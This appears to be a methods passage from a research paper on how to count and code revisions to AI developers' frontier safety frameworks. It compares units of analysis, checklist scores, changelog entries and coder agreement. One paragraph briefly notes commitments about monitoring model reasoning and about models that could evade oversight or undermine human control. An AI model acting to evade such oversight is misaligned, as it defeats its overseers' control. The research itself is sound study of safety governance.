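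Coders give each item one topic. Depending on the source, an item may be a bill, a congressional hearing, a news story or a single statement within a president's speech. A thousand-page bill therefore counts the same as a one-page bill. This does little harm as long as researchers compare each source with itself over time. If health accounts for a growing share of hearings, Congress is holding relatively more hearings on health.

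When an item covers several subjects, coders choose the predominant one based on the policy area rather than the group affected. For example, they code a bill on mental health care for veterans under mental health. If an item covers several subtopics of one major topic about equally, they use a general subtopic.

Giving a mixed bill a single code loses part of its content. In 2010 Congress passed the Health Care and Education Reconciliation Act, which amended that year's health insurance reform and ended new federally guaranteed student loans from private lenders. If a coder files the act under health, the education series omits a major change to student lending.

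The predominant-subject rule would work less well for coding the direction of a change. A coder can usually tell which subject takes up most of a bill, but the amount of text doesn't reliably show which of two changes matters more. If a developer drops outside testing in one sentence and spends a page on a new outside review of its reports, the new review is not necessarily the bigger change.

The researchers recode older items whenever they revise a category, so that a series stays consistent over decades. Otherwise, a jump in the series might only reflect a change in the codebook. For example, immigration was originally a subtopic of labor and later became a major topic. Because immigration items already had their own subtopic, researchers could move them without rereading everything filed under labor.

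The agendas projects record an item's topic, but not the direction in which it would change policy. A bill to expand health insurance and a bill to restrict it get the same topic code. A study of safety frameworks could use a fixed list of topics and recode old documents as these projects do, but it would need a separate code for whether a revision tightens or loosens a framework.

Coders could use Zhu's nine categories of commitment as units. Six concern testing: which risks the developer tests for, when it tests, what method it uses, which outsiders it involves, what it discloses and how it responds to the results. The other three are governance, security and mitigations. Each pair of versions would then get at most nine codes, even if the newer version is a complete rewrite, such as Anthropic's version 3.0.

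### Scoring against 65 criteria

A checklist uses narrower topics and scores each version on how well it addresses them. The change in score between versions then replaces a code for tightening or loosening.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) has the most detailed checklist. It scores all twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups, each worth a quarter of the total: risk identification, risk analysis and evaluation, risk treatment, and risk governance. Within each group, more important criteria count for more.

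Each criterion has a description of what a high score requires. For external audit, for example, the scorers look for outside reviews of the company's risks, its controls and its adherence to the framework, preferably by fully independent reviewers with enough access. They then choose one of seven scores:

| Score | Treatment of the criterion in the framework |
|---|---|
| 0% | No mention |
| 10% | Minimal reference, with almost no detail |
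| 25% | Limited information |
| 50% | Adequate information, with important gaps |
| 75% | Substantial detail, with minor gaps |
| 90% | Comprehensive detail |
| 100% | The highest possible standard |

In the revised text of March 2026, the median developer scores 18 percent overall. A developer that matched the best score on every criterion would reach 51 percent. On governance, scores run from 7 percent for Cohere to 49 percent for Anthropic.

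The scorers considered only the frameworks. An earlier round of ratings in 2024 had also credited companies for research papers and model cards, which describe individual models. A developer's score could therefore fall between the two rounds even if its framework hadn't changed. Building a consistent series over time would require rescoring the older frameworks under the current rules, much as the agendas projects recode old bills.

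### Which revisions lowered which scores

xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks while Stelling and colleagues were working, so the team could compare versions under the same criteria. It reports two kinds of change at xAI and five at Google DeepMind that lowered scores.

| Revision | What changed | Criteria with a lower score |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | Dropped the commitment to have outsiders test its safeguards | Outside verification of deployment safeguards; outside replication of evaluations; external audit |
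| xAI, February to August 2025 | Made several commitments discretionary | Outside verification of deployment safeguards; external audit; escalation procedures; information sharing |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Replaced four named sources of evidence with "post-market monitoring" | Monitoring of mitigations |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Changed a promise to update safety cases from "will" to "may" | Monitoring of mitigations |
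| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Made its capability thresholds less precise | Definition of risk thresholds; definition of risk tolerance |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Allowed deployment decisions to depend partly on competitors' risks | Definition of risk tolerance |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function" | Committee advising management |

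Risk tolerance here means the maximum level of risk the company will accept. As an example of discretionary wording, xAI had promised to notify law enforcement of incidents immediately, and now says it "may notify" them. Google DeepMind made its thresholds less precise by substituting a general reference to "uplift in reference scenarios" for specific descriptions of help with biological and chemical weapons, merging two cyberattack thresholds into one, and removing the numerical example from its threshold for AI research.

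Stelling and colleagues name the criteria whose scores fell but don't report the size of each fall in this comparison. The scoring rules still allow some estimates. xAI's August framework scores 10 percent on external audit. The next score up is 25 percent, so the revision must have cost at least 15 points on that criterion. External audit is half of the audit score, which is a fifth of the governance score, which is a quarter of the total. The smallest possible effect on xAI's total is therefore

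15 × ½ × ⅕ × ¼ ≈ 0.4 percentage points

Even a drastic change has a limited effect on the total score. The criterion for a policy of halting development when safeguards are inadequate carries 3.25 percent of the weight, so a developer that deleted a perfect policy would lose just over three points. Loosenings are therefore easier to detect in the scores for individual criteria than in the total.

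Some lower scores don't affect the total. When scoring safeguards for released models, the team uses the score for outside verification only if it exceeds the average for the developer's own measures and evidence. The team reasons that a company can show by either route that its safeguards work. If the developer's own measures average 19 percent, lowering the outside verification score from 10 percent to zero doesn't change its total.

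### When the score changes but the framework doesn't

Scores also depend on the scorers' judgment. OpenAI's governance score fell from 39 percent in the December text to 35 percent in the March table, and G42's fell from 42 to 38 percent, although neither company had published a new version of its framework in between. The scorers had reconsidered some criteria, and lowered OpenAI's score for external audit, for instance, from 75 to 50 percent.

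Stelling and colleagues say that the revision lowered Google DeepMind's score on the criterion for monitoring mitigations, partly because safety cases now "may be updated if deemed necessary by post-market monitoring". Yet in the March text they quote the same passage to explain why Google DeepMind has the highest score of any developer on this criterion, 75 percent. The December text gave the same version of the framework 50 percent.

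The two judgments of that passage are compatible, because a commitment can be looser than it used to be and still be more explicit than anything competitors have promised. The 25-point rise came from rescoring an unchanged document, but a reader who only compared the two sets of scores would have thought the document had been tightened. Researchers measuring a revision should have the same people score both versions at the same time.

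### What a fixed checklist hides

Zhu found 34 changes in xAI's revision and 32 in Google DeepMind's, including additions, far more than Stelling and colleagues list for the same two revisions. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because Stelling and colleagues were illustrating how commitments had weakened, not compiling a full inventory. The changes that appear in both studies also aren't independent confirmation, because Zhu used all five of Stelling and colleagues' Google DeepMind changes as examples to guide the coding.

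The difference also arises because a checklist groups changes. If each of Google DeepMind's three threshold changes counts separately, the five rows in the table contain seven loosenings, but they affect only four criteria. The less specific monitoring and the weaker promise about safety cases lower the same score, so a reader who saw only that score couldn't tell whether the company had made one of these changes or both.

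A checklist can also count one change several times, so large units don't always produce smaller counts. When xAI dropped outside testing of its safeguards, it lost points on three criteria. Someone who counted the criteria whose scores fell would record three loosenings at xAI for one dropped commitment, but only one at Google DeepMind for two separate edits.

Other changes are too small to affect a score. The checklist's description of a good testing schedule requires a fixed interval, "e.g., every 6 months", and a trigger based on the computing power used in training. Anthropic's version 2.2 had both, and in December it received 100 percent. But a six-month interval satisfies the description as well as the three-month one it had replaced, so that loosening can't lower the score, though removing the interval altogether could.

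A score of zero can't show further weakening. On the scale, zero means that the framework doesn't mention the subject, but scorers also give zero to arrangements that don't qualify. For example, only G42 and Meta score above zero for having a management committee dedicated to risk. According to Stelling and colleagues, the other ten companies rely on informal structures or on structures that aren't specific to risk. If one of them weakened such a structure, its score would stay at zero.

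Some commitments fit none of the 65 criteria. For example, no criterion addresses which of a developer's models the framework covers. Meta narrowed its framework to exclude models that only match the most capable existing ones, which can exempt a model from every test and safeguard in the document. A scorer could judge each test and safeguard the same as before and miss this change.

The agendas projects avoid this gap because every bill has to go under some topic. A checklist has no place for promises its designers didn't anticipate. Researchers could add a criterion for which models a policy covers and rescore the old versions, or keep a separate list of changes that fit no criterion. Either way, someone still has to read both versions to find changes the checklist doesn't cover.

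### Entries in the developer's changelog

Developers sometimes supply large units themselves by listing the main changes as separate entries in a changelog or announcement. A researcher could code each entry as a tightening or a loosening. This takes little time, and the developer knows what it meant to change.

The entries vary greatly in size. For each revision, Zhu counted both the separate items in the published account and the material changes, including additions.

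| Revision | Entries | Material changes | Changes per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 12 | 42 | 3.5 |
| Microsoft, 1 to 2026 version | 6 | 21 | 3.5 |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 6 | 27 | 4.5 |
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 11 | 79 | 7.2 |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 3 | 24 | 8.0 |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 3 | 32 | 10.7 |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 7 | 81 | 11.6 |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 3 | 86 | 28.7 |

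Anthropic's version 3.0 has the most material changes of the eight revisions, but it is one of the three smallest by number of entries, a measure that ranks OpenAI's revision as the largest.

The ratios also don't show how much the entries leave out. OpenAI and Microsoft both have 3.5 material changes per entry, but OpenAI's account at least vaguely indicates 32 of its 42 changes, while Microsoft's indicates only eight of 21. Even careful coding of Microsoft's entries would miss the other 13.

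Entries differ in precision even when they concern a single commitment. Meta stated that its measure for high-risk models had changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", so a reader can see which commitment became looser. Microsoft wrote "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" when it lengthened the interval between discussions of its framework, and a coder couldn't tell from that entry whether the discussions would become more or less frequent. Google DeepMind removed the numerical example from its research threshold in a revision that it said had "sharpened" its capability levels, so someone who coded the announcement would probably record a tightening.

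Whoever writes the changelog decides what counts as one change, and can make loosenings look less common without writing anything false. Suppose a developer tightens four commitments and loosens eight, then gives each tightening its own entry and covers all the loosenings with "We made our procedures more flexible." Loosenings would make up one of the five entries (20 percent) but eight of the twelve changed commitments (67 percent).

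There is some evidence that developers describe loosenings in broader terms than tightenings. In the eight revisions with a published account, the accounts only vaguely indicated 37 percent of the loosenings Zhu found and 22 percent of the tightenings. They entirely omitted similar shares of each, at 33 and 30 percent. The difference need not reflect an intent to mislead. Zhu suggests that changelog writers may describe a revision by the themes they saw in it while working on it, and may simply want to promote the new provisions.

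Changelog entries are more useful for checking a count of changes than for producing one. Each entry that describes a substantive change should match at least one change in the researcher's list. If an entry has no match, the researcher may have overlooked a passage, or the developer may have described an edit that didn't alter any commitment.

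## How the tally changes with the unit

Suppose a revision changes ten provisions, loosening six and tightening four. (A provision here is any passage that a reader would take as a single promise or rule.) If each provision counts once, the loosening share is 60 percent. A coder who uses a smaller unit may find several units in some of the provisions, and those provisions then count several times. If provision i contains kᵢ changed units, and all of them move in the same direction, the share becomes

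loosening share = sum of kᵢ over the loosened provisions ÷ sum of kᵢ over all changed provisions

If the coder splits only the four tightened provisions into three each, there are six loosenings and twelve tightenings, and the share of loosenings falls from 60 percent to 33 percent. Splitting only the six loosened provisions gives eighteen loosenings and four tightenings, which raises the share to 82 percent. Splitting all ten gives eighteen loosenings out of thirty, so the share stays at 60 percent.

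A finer unit therefore moves the share only if it splits provisions of one kind more than the other. The same relationship can be written as a ratio:

loosenings per tightening = (loosened provisions ÷ tightened provisions) × (average units per loosened provision ÷ average units per tightened provision)

This version shows how unevenly a new unit would have to split commitments to overturn a published result. Zhu found 230 loosenings and 76 tightenings, about three to one. A different unit would bring the share of loosenings down to half only if it divided the tightened commitments about three times as finely as the loosened ones. For OpenAI's revision, with 30 loosenings and two tightenings, it would have to divide them fifteen times as finely. Meta's revision had 11 loosenings and 13 tightenings, so the majority would switch if a new unit divided the loosened commitments only 1.2 times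 as finely as the tightened ones.

### Deletions and edits

The number kᵢ counts only the units that changed. When a developer deletes a provision, every unit in it disappears, but an edit often affects only one. Finer units therefore give deletions more weight than edits. New provisions don't offset this extra weight, because the loosening share leaves out additions.

Zhu's counts allow a rough estimate of this effect. In the eight revisions for which the developer published some account, developers weakened 148 commitments, removed 31, moved eight elsewhere and tightened 54. Counting the first three groups as loosenings gives a loosening share of 78 percent. If every commitment consisted of three smaller units and every edit changed only one of them, each removed or relocated commitment would count three times. There would then be 265 loosenings and 54 tightenings, for a loosening share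 of 83 percent. The effect is modest here because developers edited far more commitments than they deleted. It would be larger in a revision consisting mainly of deletions.

### Seven passages under five units

The table applies each unit to seven real changes. Zhu quotes both versions of the first five passages and is the source of their codes in the commitments column. The other entries apply the rules from the earlier sections to the wording. The clauses are quasi-sentences. Different actions or triggers count as separate obligations, but a list of objects does not split an obligation. The topics column assumes that the passage decides the code for its whole subject. The table leaves out additions.

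| Passage | Sentences | Clauses | Commitments | Obligations | Topics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's pause on training, 2.2 to 3.0 | 4 looser | 4 looser | 1 looser | 4 looser | 1 looser |
| Anthropic's security audits, 2.2 to 3.0 | 4 looser | 5 looser | 1 looser (relocated) | 2 looser | 1 looser |
| Microsoft's review interval, 1 to 2026 version | 1 looser | 1 looser | 1 looser | 1 looser | 1 looser |
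| Google DeepMind's research threshold, 2.0 to 3.0 | 1 looser | 1 looser | 1 looser | No duty (1 looser definition) | 1 looser |
| Meta's high-risk rule, 1.1 to 2 | 2 looser, 1 tighter | 2 looser, 1 tighter | 1 mixed (counted as looser) | 1 looser, 1 tighter | 1 looser |
| Google DeepMind's security level, 3.0 to 3.1 | 3 tighter | 3 tighter | 1 tighter | 3 tighter | 1 tighter |
| Google DeepMind's misalignment checks, 3.0 to 3.1 | 1 tighter | 1 tighter | 1 tighter | 1 tighter | 1 tighter |
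| Loosening share | 12 of 17 (71%) | 13 of 18 (72%) | 5 of 7 (71%) | 8 of 13 (62%) | 5 of 7 (71%) |

The passage on pausing training in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) has four sentences, which cover the ban on training, monitoring, pauses and preparing staff. In version 3.0, Anthropic promises only to delay development "as needed" in two situations. In one, it has a clear lead in building a highly capable model but can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. In the other, all competitors with such models can make that argument, and Anthropic doesn't yet match their safety measures. Even if a coder matches this delay to the old pause, the count is four changed sentences, because the pause is looser and the other three sentences are gone. The count is also four by clause, since each sentence makes one statement, and four by obligation,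 once the coder rewrites "This is achieved by monitoring" as a duty of the company. A topic coder gives a single code to everything Anthropic says about what it will do when safeguards aren't ready, including a promise to delete model weights that was also removed from this section.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy required plans to audit the security program and share the findings with management. Anthropic expected the audits to include three things: an independent check of its threat modeling and risk assessments; a sample-based audit of its controls; and testing by renowned outside experts. The punctuation rule gives four sentences because semicolons separate the three components. There are five clauses because the opening sentence contains two numbered actions. There are two obligations, to audit and to report, because the three expected components only describe the audits.

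The commitment code depends on another document, Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework. Zhu first recorded a removal, then changed it to a relocation because Anthropic states there that it regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. The passage Zhu quotes doesn't mention reporting to management or the testers' reputation. A coder who still accepted it as equivalent, and didn't count relocations as loosenings, would record no loosening under any unit. Zhu also had to use the framework's July 2026 text, which is five months later than version 3.0 of the policy, because Anthropic had withdrawn the earlier texts from its portal.

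Microsoft changed its review interval from "Every six months" to "At least every twelve months" in a sentence with one main verb, so the count is one whether the unit is the sentence, clause, commitment or obligation. The topic code is less certain because it covers everything Microsoft promises about governance, and a coder might decide that other governance changes matter more.

Google DeepMind's old and new definitions of its research threshold are each a sentence fragment making one statement. Zhu counts the change as a loosened commitment, although the codebook excludes definitions. Someone who counts obligations would find none in the passage and would record the changed definition separately. In Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), at least three other provisions depend on whether a model has reached such a threshold. The company will develop safeguards and a safety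 case for the model, will not deploy it externally until a governance body approves that case, and aims to inform the authorities if the model poses a serious unmitigated risk to the public. A coder who recorded the new definition under each provision it affects could therefore count three loosenings. A coder who counts by topic would group this change with Google DeepMind's other threshold changes and count one.

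In version 1.1, Meta's rule for high-risk models consisted of the heading "Do not release", an instruction to reduce the risk to moderate levels, and a sentence banning external release. Version 2 loosens the heading to "Deploy with mitigations" and loosens the ban by adding an exception. The instruction now also requires Meta to validate its mitigations before deployment, which a coder who takes each sentence separately will record as a tightening. A coder who counts obligations will treat the heading and the ban as one, because they express the same rule, and the duty to mitigate as another.

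That tightening is doubtful, however. Version 1.1 didn't allow Meta to release a high-risk model, so the validation requirement is a condition on a new permission. A coder who splits a mixed change into parts can end up counting the conditions of a loosening as tightenings.

Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommended level 2 on a security scale from the research organization RAND for models that reach the thresholds for assisting with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or harmful manipulation. *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) raises the recommendation for all three to "Security level 2+", which adds protection against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers. The edit changes three table entries, which count as three sentences, three clauses and, because each threshold is a separate trigger, three obligations. Coders could count them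 as one commitment to a higher standard or as three commitments, one for each threshold. Google DeepMind gives the change a single entry in its changelog, and the newsletter article *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* also presents it as one improvement.

Misalignment is the risk that a model pursues goals its developer didn't intend. In version 3.0 of its safety policy, Google DeepMind called its section on this risk "illustrative only" and wrote that automated monitoring of a model's reasoning "may be applied" in some internal uses. Version 3.1 has four sentences about what happens once a model can evade basic oversight. The company will assess the risk periodically, may consider several kinds of evidence, will take account of risky internal uses, and will apply extra safeguards if it finds the risk unacceptable without them. Only the promise of safeguards has a counterpart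 in the old section, so it is the only tightening under any unit of analysis. The other three sentences are additions.

The topic code does not show a loosening in the same section. Version 3.0 also had a higher threshold for models that could undermine human control even under monitoring, and Google DeepMind stated that it was "actively researching" how to deal with them. Under Zhu's rules, such statements of present practice count as commitments, so deleting this one is a loosening.

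Across the seven passages, the number of units rises from seven commitments to 18 clauses, but the loosening share hardly changes, because the loosened and tightened passages split to a similar extent. The share is lower when obligations are the unit, mainly because the audits yield two loosenings instead of five. The definition is also not counted, and Meta's heading and ban count as one loosening instead of two. These shares can't be generalized to other safety frameworks, since the passages were chosen as illustrations, and in a different selection the share could easily vary with the unit. With only Anthropic's pause and Google DeepMind's misalignment checks, it would be 50 percent by commitment and 80 percent by sentence, because the four sentences Anthropic replaced count as four loosenings, while the four Google DeepMind wrote count as one tightening.

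### When several duties become one

Developers also merge provisions, and then the number of changes depends on how the coder matches the two versions. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy lists five things that the ASL-3 Security Standard includes:

- building strong access controls around sensitive assets;
- securing the chain of software and hardware used to develop models;
- monitoring for threats and testing for vulnerabilities;
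- investing enough in security, which Anthropic expected to take roughly 5 to 10 percent of its employees;
- following existing guidance on protecting model weights.

In version 3.0, Anthropic promises to "maintain or improve on our ASL-3 protections", which include several named safeguards against misuse and "a number of noteworthy security controls". It says the specifics may change but that it will keep measures at least as robust. The policy no longer presents the five duties as a list.

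A coder can treat this in at least four ways. To see how each one affects the share, suppose the rest of the revision contains three loosenings and four tightenings.

| How the coder matches the two versions | Codes | Loosening share of the whole revision |
|---|---|---|
| The general promise is new | 5 removals, 1 addition | 8 of 12 (67%) |
| The general promise is the successor of each duty | 5 weakenings | 8 of 12 (67%) |
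| The five duties were parts of one commitment | 1 weakening | 4 of 8 (50%) |
| The general promise preserves the old protections | No material change | 3 of 7 (43%) |

Recording a loosening seems better than recording no material change, even though "maintain or improve" makes the existing protections a minimum. The company can now replace any of the five measures with something it considers equally robust, and a reader can't learn from the policy which controls the company has to keep. The staffing estimate is also gone. The coder still has to decide whether to record one loosening or five.

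Zhu's codes give some support to both. The requirement for security audits comes directly after these five duties in version 2.2, and Zhu lists it as a separate commitment, which is a precedent for separating the items in the standard. But when Google DeepMind replaced three named councils with an "appropriate governance function", Zhu counted one loosening, where a coder who treated each council as a separate unit would have counted three.

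The opposite revision would produce a different number. Suppose Anthropic had replaced the general promise with the five specific duties. Zhu's procedure starts from the earlier version, so the coder would match the general promise to one of the duties, or to all of them together, and record at most one tightening. Any duties left over would be additions. Merging the five duties into the general promise, however, can count as five loosenings.

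A researcher can avoid this by treating provisions that a coder has linked across the two versions as a single group. The merger would then count as one loosening and the split as one tightening. A group can get very large in a rewrite, though, because a vague general promise may be linked to dozens of earlier ones. Researchers who group provisions should therefore publish how many provisions each group contains.

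### Changes in both directions

Mixed changes affect Zhu's total more than the few mergers that can be traced here. Of the material changes, 54 tightened a commitment in one respect and loosened it in another, and Zhu's codebook counts each of these as a loosening. This rule prevents a developer from hiding a serious loosening behind a small improvement, but it also counts a large improvement with a minor exception as a loosening.

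The table shows how the result depends on this rule and on the treatment of additions. The rows marked "published" are Zhu's results, and the others are new calculations from Zhu's counts.

| Counting rule | Loosenings | Tightenings | Loosening share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed changes are loosenings, additions left out (published) | 230 | 76 | 75% |
| Mixed changes and additions left out (published) | 177 | 75 | 70% |
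| Each mixed change counts once in each direction | 230 | 130 | 64% |
| Mixed changes are tightenings | 177 | 129 | 58% |
| Additions are tightenings | 230 | 249 | 48% |
| Additions are tightenings, and each mixed change counts once in each direction | 230 | 303 | 43% |

The published figures contain small inconsistencies. Zhu's main table lists seven tightenings in Google DeepMind's revision from version 2.0 to 3.0, which would bring the total for all twelve revisions to 307 changes to existing commitments, but the text and a later table use 306. Leaving out the 54 mixed changes reduces the number of loosenings by only 53, so one of the mixed changes apparently has a different code. These discrepancies change no percentage in the table by more than a fraction of a point.

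Counting each mixed change once as a loosening and once as a tightening lowers the share from 75 to 64 percent. This is similar to what happens when a coder divides commitments into clauses or obligations and the two changes fall into different units. Real splitting would have a less regular effect, because some mixed changes can't be divided, such as a change to both the number of tests and the models they cover in a single clause, and others might yield three loosenings and one tightening. As with Meta's rule, some of the tightenings might only be conditions on a new permission.

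Loosenings remain the majority even if every mixed change counts as a tightening. Zhu's finding about existing commitments therefore doesn't depend on the rule for mixed changes, although the exact percentage does.

### New commitments

Additions have a larger effect. Zhu found 173 commitments with no counterpart in the earlier version, and if they all count as tightenings, the loosening share drops to 48 percent. Much of that drop comes from version 2 of Meta's framework, which added 57 commitments. Without that revision, the share would be 55 percent with all remaining additions counted as tightenings.

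The change of rule also alters the results for individual revisions. Loosenings are the majority in nine of the twelve when additions are left out, but in six when additions count as tightenings, with xAI's August 2025 revision evenly divided. The loosening share falls from 69 to 43 percent for Microsoft, from 73 to 46 percent for Naver and from 46 to 14 percent for Meta. Naver's figure is unreliable because its 2024 framework is public in English only as a summary page. Zhu warns that a promise in the new framework can look like an addition just because the summary left it out.

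Coders have good reasons not to count every addition as a tightening. A new statement with "may" can give the company more freedom, and what looks like an addition can be a new version of an old promise that the coder failed to match.

Like the number of deletions, the number of additions is especially sensitive to the unit, because every piece of a new passage counts as an addition. When Google DeepMind introduced its higher security level, it added one sentence defining the level and a list of six examples separated by semicolons. Under the punctuation rule, these are seven added sentences. They would outnumber the three changed table entries, even though Google DeepMind writes only that the level "may include" the measures in the examples.

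But leaving additions out while counting removals as loosenings creates a bias, which becomes clear if the revisions are run backwards. Take the eight revisions with a published account, which contain 151 additions as well as the 187 loosenings and 54 tightenings. Imagine that the developers had started with the later versions and replaced them with the earlier ones:

- The 151 additions become removals and the 54 tightenings become loosenings, for a total of 205 loosenings.
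- The 148 weakened commitments become tightenings.
- The 39 removed or relocated commitments become additions, so they drop out of the share.

When the versions are read in reverse order, 205 of 353 revisions, or 58 percent, count as loosenings. The forward share is 78 percent, so the reversed share would be 22 percent if the measure treated both directions alike. Instead, developers seem to be mostly loosening their frameworks in either order. Zhu's rule for mixed changes would raise the reversed share further, because it counts a mixed change as a loosening in both directions.

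A researcher can remove most of this bias by either leaving out both removals and additions or counting both. Leaving out both limits the comparison to commitments that survive in some form. In the eight revisions, 148 of these became weaker and 54 stricter, so 73 percent of the changes were loosenings. Counting both gives 187 loosenings among 392 changes, or 48 percent.

The 73 percent figure is good evidence that when developers changed a promise they retained, they usually made it less strict. The 48 percent figure covers all changes, including new promises, and among these, loosenings and other changes are about equally common. A company can loosen old promises and add new ones at the same time, as Anthropic did when it gave up its pause on training and introduced regular risk reports. Whether the new promises make up for the old ones depends on what they require, which neither percentage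 measures.

### Zhu's recount by section

Zhu tested how a larger unit affects the study's main result, the share of material changes that developers fail to announce clearly. The concern was that a developer may describe several changes in one sentence that is too vague to identify any of them. In that case, splitting one commitment into three counts one unannounced change as three.

For the recount, Zhu grouped the 392 changes in the eight revisions by section, which produced 170 units. A change to an existing commitment belongs to its section in the earlier version, and an addition belongs to its section in the later one.

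| Unit | Missing from the account or only vaguely indicated | Missing entirely |
|---|---|---|
| Commitment (392 changes) | 64% | 30% |
| Section (170 units) | 49% | 20% |

Most of the drop from 64 to 49 percent comes from the rule for combining changes. Zhu counts a section as announced if the developer clearly announced any change in it, so a section with one announced and five unannounced changes counts as announced. Zhu also tried a majority rule, which counts a section as unannounced if more than half of its changes are, and got 58 percent. Moving from commitments to sections therefore lowers the unannounced rate by six points under the majority rule, and Zhu's original rule lowers it by another nine.

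The generous rule can be expected to lower the unannounced rate somewhat even if developers announce changes at random. If every section contained exactly two changes, and each had an independent 64 percent chance of being unannounced, both would be unannounced in 0.64 × 0.64, or about 41 percent of sections. With more changes per section, the figure would be lower still. A lower rate for a larger unit is therefore not a sign that developers are better at announcing their big changes.

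Zhu doesn't report how many sections became looser or stricter, so the recount doesn't show what would happen to the loosening share of 75 percent. The result would depend on where the loosenings are and on the rule for sections that changed in both directions. Here is an invented revision with nine changes:

| Section | Loosenings | Tightenings | Code by majority | Code if any loosening counts |
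|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security | 5 | 0 | Looser | Looser |
| Testing | 1 | 2 | Tighter | Looser |
| Governance | 0 | 1 | Tighter | Tighter |
| Loosening share | 6 of 9 (67%) | | 1 of 3 (33%) | 2 of 3 (67%) |

Most of the loosenings are in one section, so under the majority rule they count once and the tightenings outnumber them. Under the other rule, a single loosening decides the code for testing, and the share is the same as when commitments are the unit. Real revisions may be less lopsided, but Anthropic's version 3.0 alone contains 56 loosenings, and several of the changes discussed above come from the same two sections of version 2.2.

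Sections also work poorly as a unit when a framework has been rewritten. Zhu assigns existing commitments to the old headings and additions to the new ones, so a deleted promise and its replacement can end up in different sections if the coder hasn't matched them. A new promise of outside review then can't offset the loss of an old one, as it could if the coder judged everything on outside review together. A direction count by topic would avoid this. Zhu has released the coding sheet with both versions of every passage and its commitment category, so another researcher could make that count without tracing the commitments again.

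## Whether different coders mark off the same units

Every recount of a revision starts from a list of units that someone has already made. If a second coder following the same rules would list different units, the tally depends partly on who made the list.

Coders can disagree about the list of units, either because they put a boundary in different places or because one leaves out a passage that the other includes. They can also agree on a unit but disagree about its code, as when one thinks it became stricter and the other doesn't. Content analysts routinely test agreement on codes but have paid much less attention to boundaries. Krippendorff (2014), in *Agreement when Unitizing and Coding Finite Continua*, attributes this largely to a lack of suitable measures.

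### Equal counts with different boundaries

Suppose two coders have to mark every commitment in this invented passage of 40 words:

| Words | Text | Coder A | Coder B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | We will test every model for dangerous capabilities before release | A1 | B1 |
| 11–20 | and repeat the tests after every major update to it. | A2 | B1 |
| 21–30 | Such tests are still new, and experts dispute their value. | None | None |
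| 31–35 | We will publish the results | A3 | B2 |
| 36–40 | and notify the government promptly. | A3 | B3 |

Coder A counts the two rounds of testing as separate commitments and the two kinds of reporting as one, while Coder B does the opposite. Both readings are defensible, and both give a total of three commitments.

The oldest measure of agreement on units, which Harold Guetzkow proposed in 1950, compares only the totals:

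U = (larger total − smaller total) ÷ (sum of the two totals)

Here U is (3 − 3) ÷ (3 + 3) = 0, which indicates no disagreement, even though the coders marked off none of the same commitments. If the next version loosens everything about testing and tightens everything about reporting, Coder A records two loosenings and one tightening, so 67 percent of the changes are loosenings, while Coder B records one loosening and two tightenings, or 33 percent.

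Krippendorff's alpha for unitizing compares the boundaries. For each pair of overlapping units, the researcher counts the words that belong to one unit but not to both. A1 and A2 each cover half of B1, so each of those pairs differs by ten words. B2 and B3 each cover half of A3, so each of those pairs differs by five. The average over the four pairs is the observed disagreement:

(10 + 10 + 5 + 5) ÷ 4 = 7.5

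(A unit that lies entirely in a stretch the other coder left unmarked would count as twice its length.)

The researcher then calculates how much disagreement to expect if units of these lengths overlapped at random. When the units have no codes, this is the sum of their squared lengths divided by the sum of their lengths, taking both coders' units together:

(10² + 10² + 10² + 20² + 5² + 5²) ÷ 60 = 12.5

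Alpha is one minus the observed disagreement divided by the expected disagreement:

alpha = 1 − 7.5 ÷ 12.5 = 0.40

An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Krippendorff's usual minimum for even tentative conclusions is 0.667, and these coders' alpha is well below that.

Krippendorff also gives a coefficient for whether coders agree on which text is relevant. It would be 1.00 here, because both coders marked the same 30 words and skipped the same ten. The coefficient ignores boundaries between neighboring units, so a researcher who reported only that figure would miss the disagreement about where to divide the text. It is still useful for safety frameworks, where coders may disagree about whether a definition or a sentence with "may" belongs on the list.

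Because alpha for unitizing is calculated from lengths, a disagreement over a long promise affects it more than a disagreement over a short one, even though each promise counts once in a tally of changes. Researchers should therefore also report how many units have exactly the same boundaries on both lists, which in this example is none.

### How people divide manifestos

Most of the evidence on how consistently people divide political texts comes from the Manifesto Project. Its 2002 handbook includes a test in which trainee coders divide and code a sample text, so that the project can compare their work with an official answer. Däubler and colleagues obtained results from Volkens and describe them as the largest available test in which many people divided the same manifesto text.

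Benoit's (2012) lecture slides, *Classical quantitative content analysis*, plot the number of quasi-sentences that each trainee found. The standard deviation was 19, and the chart's scale runs from 120 to 220 units, so the typical deviation was between 9 and 16 percent of the total. The trainees varied this much even though they all had the same text and were learning the same rule of one political idea per unit.

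These figures probably understate the disagreement. Like U, they compare totals, so two coders with the same total could still have divided the text differently. Also, when trainees did especially badly, the project corrected their work and asked them to repeat the test, and Däubler and colleagues used only the second attempt for those trainees. Krippendorff, in *Inter-coder agreement in ATLAS.ti*, warns that undocumented training and discussion of difficult cases make agreement look better than an outsider could achieve from the written instructions alone.

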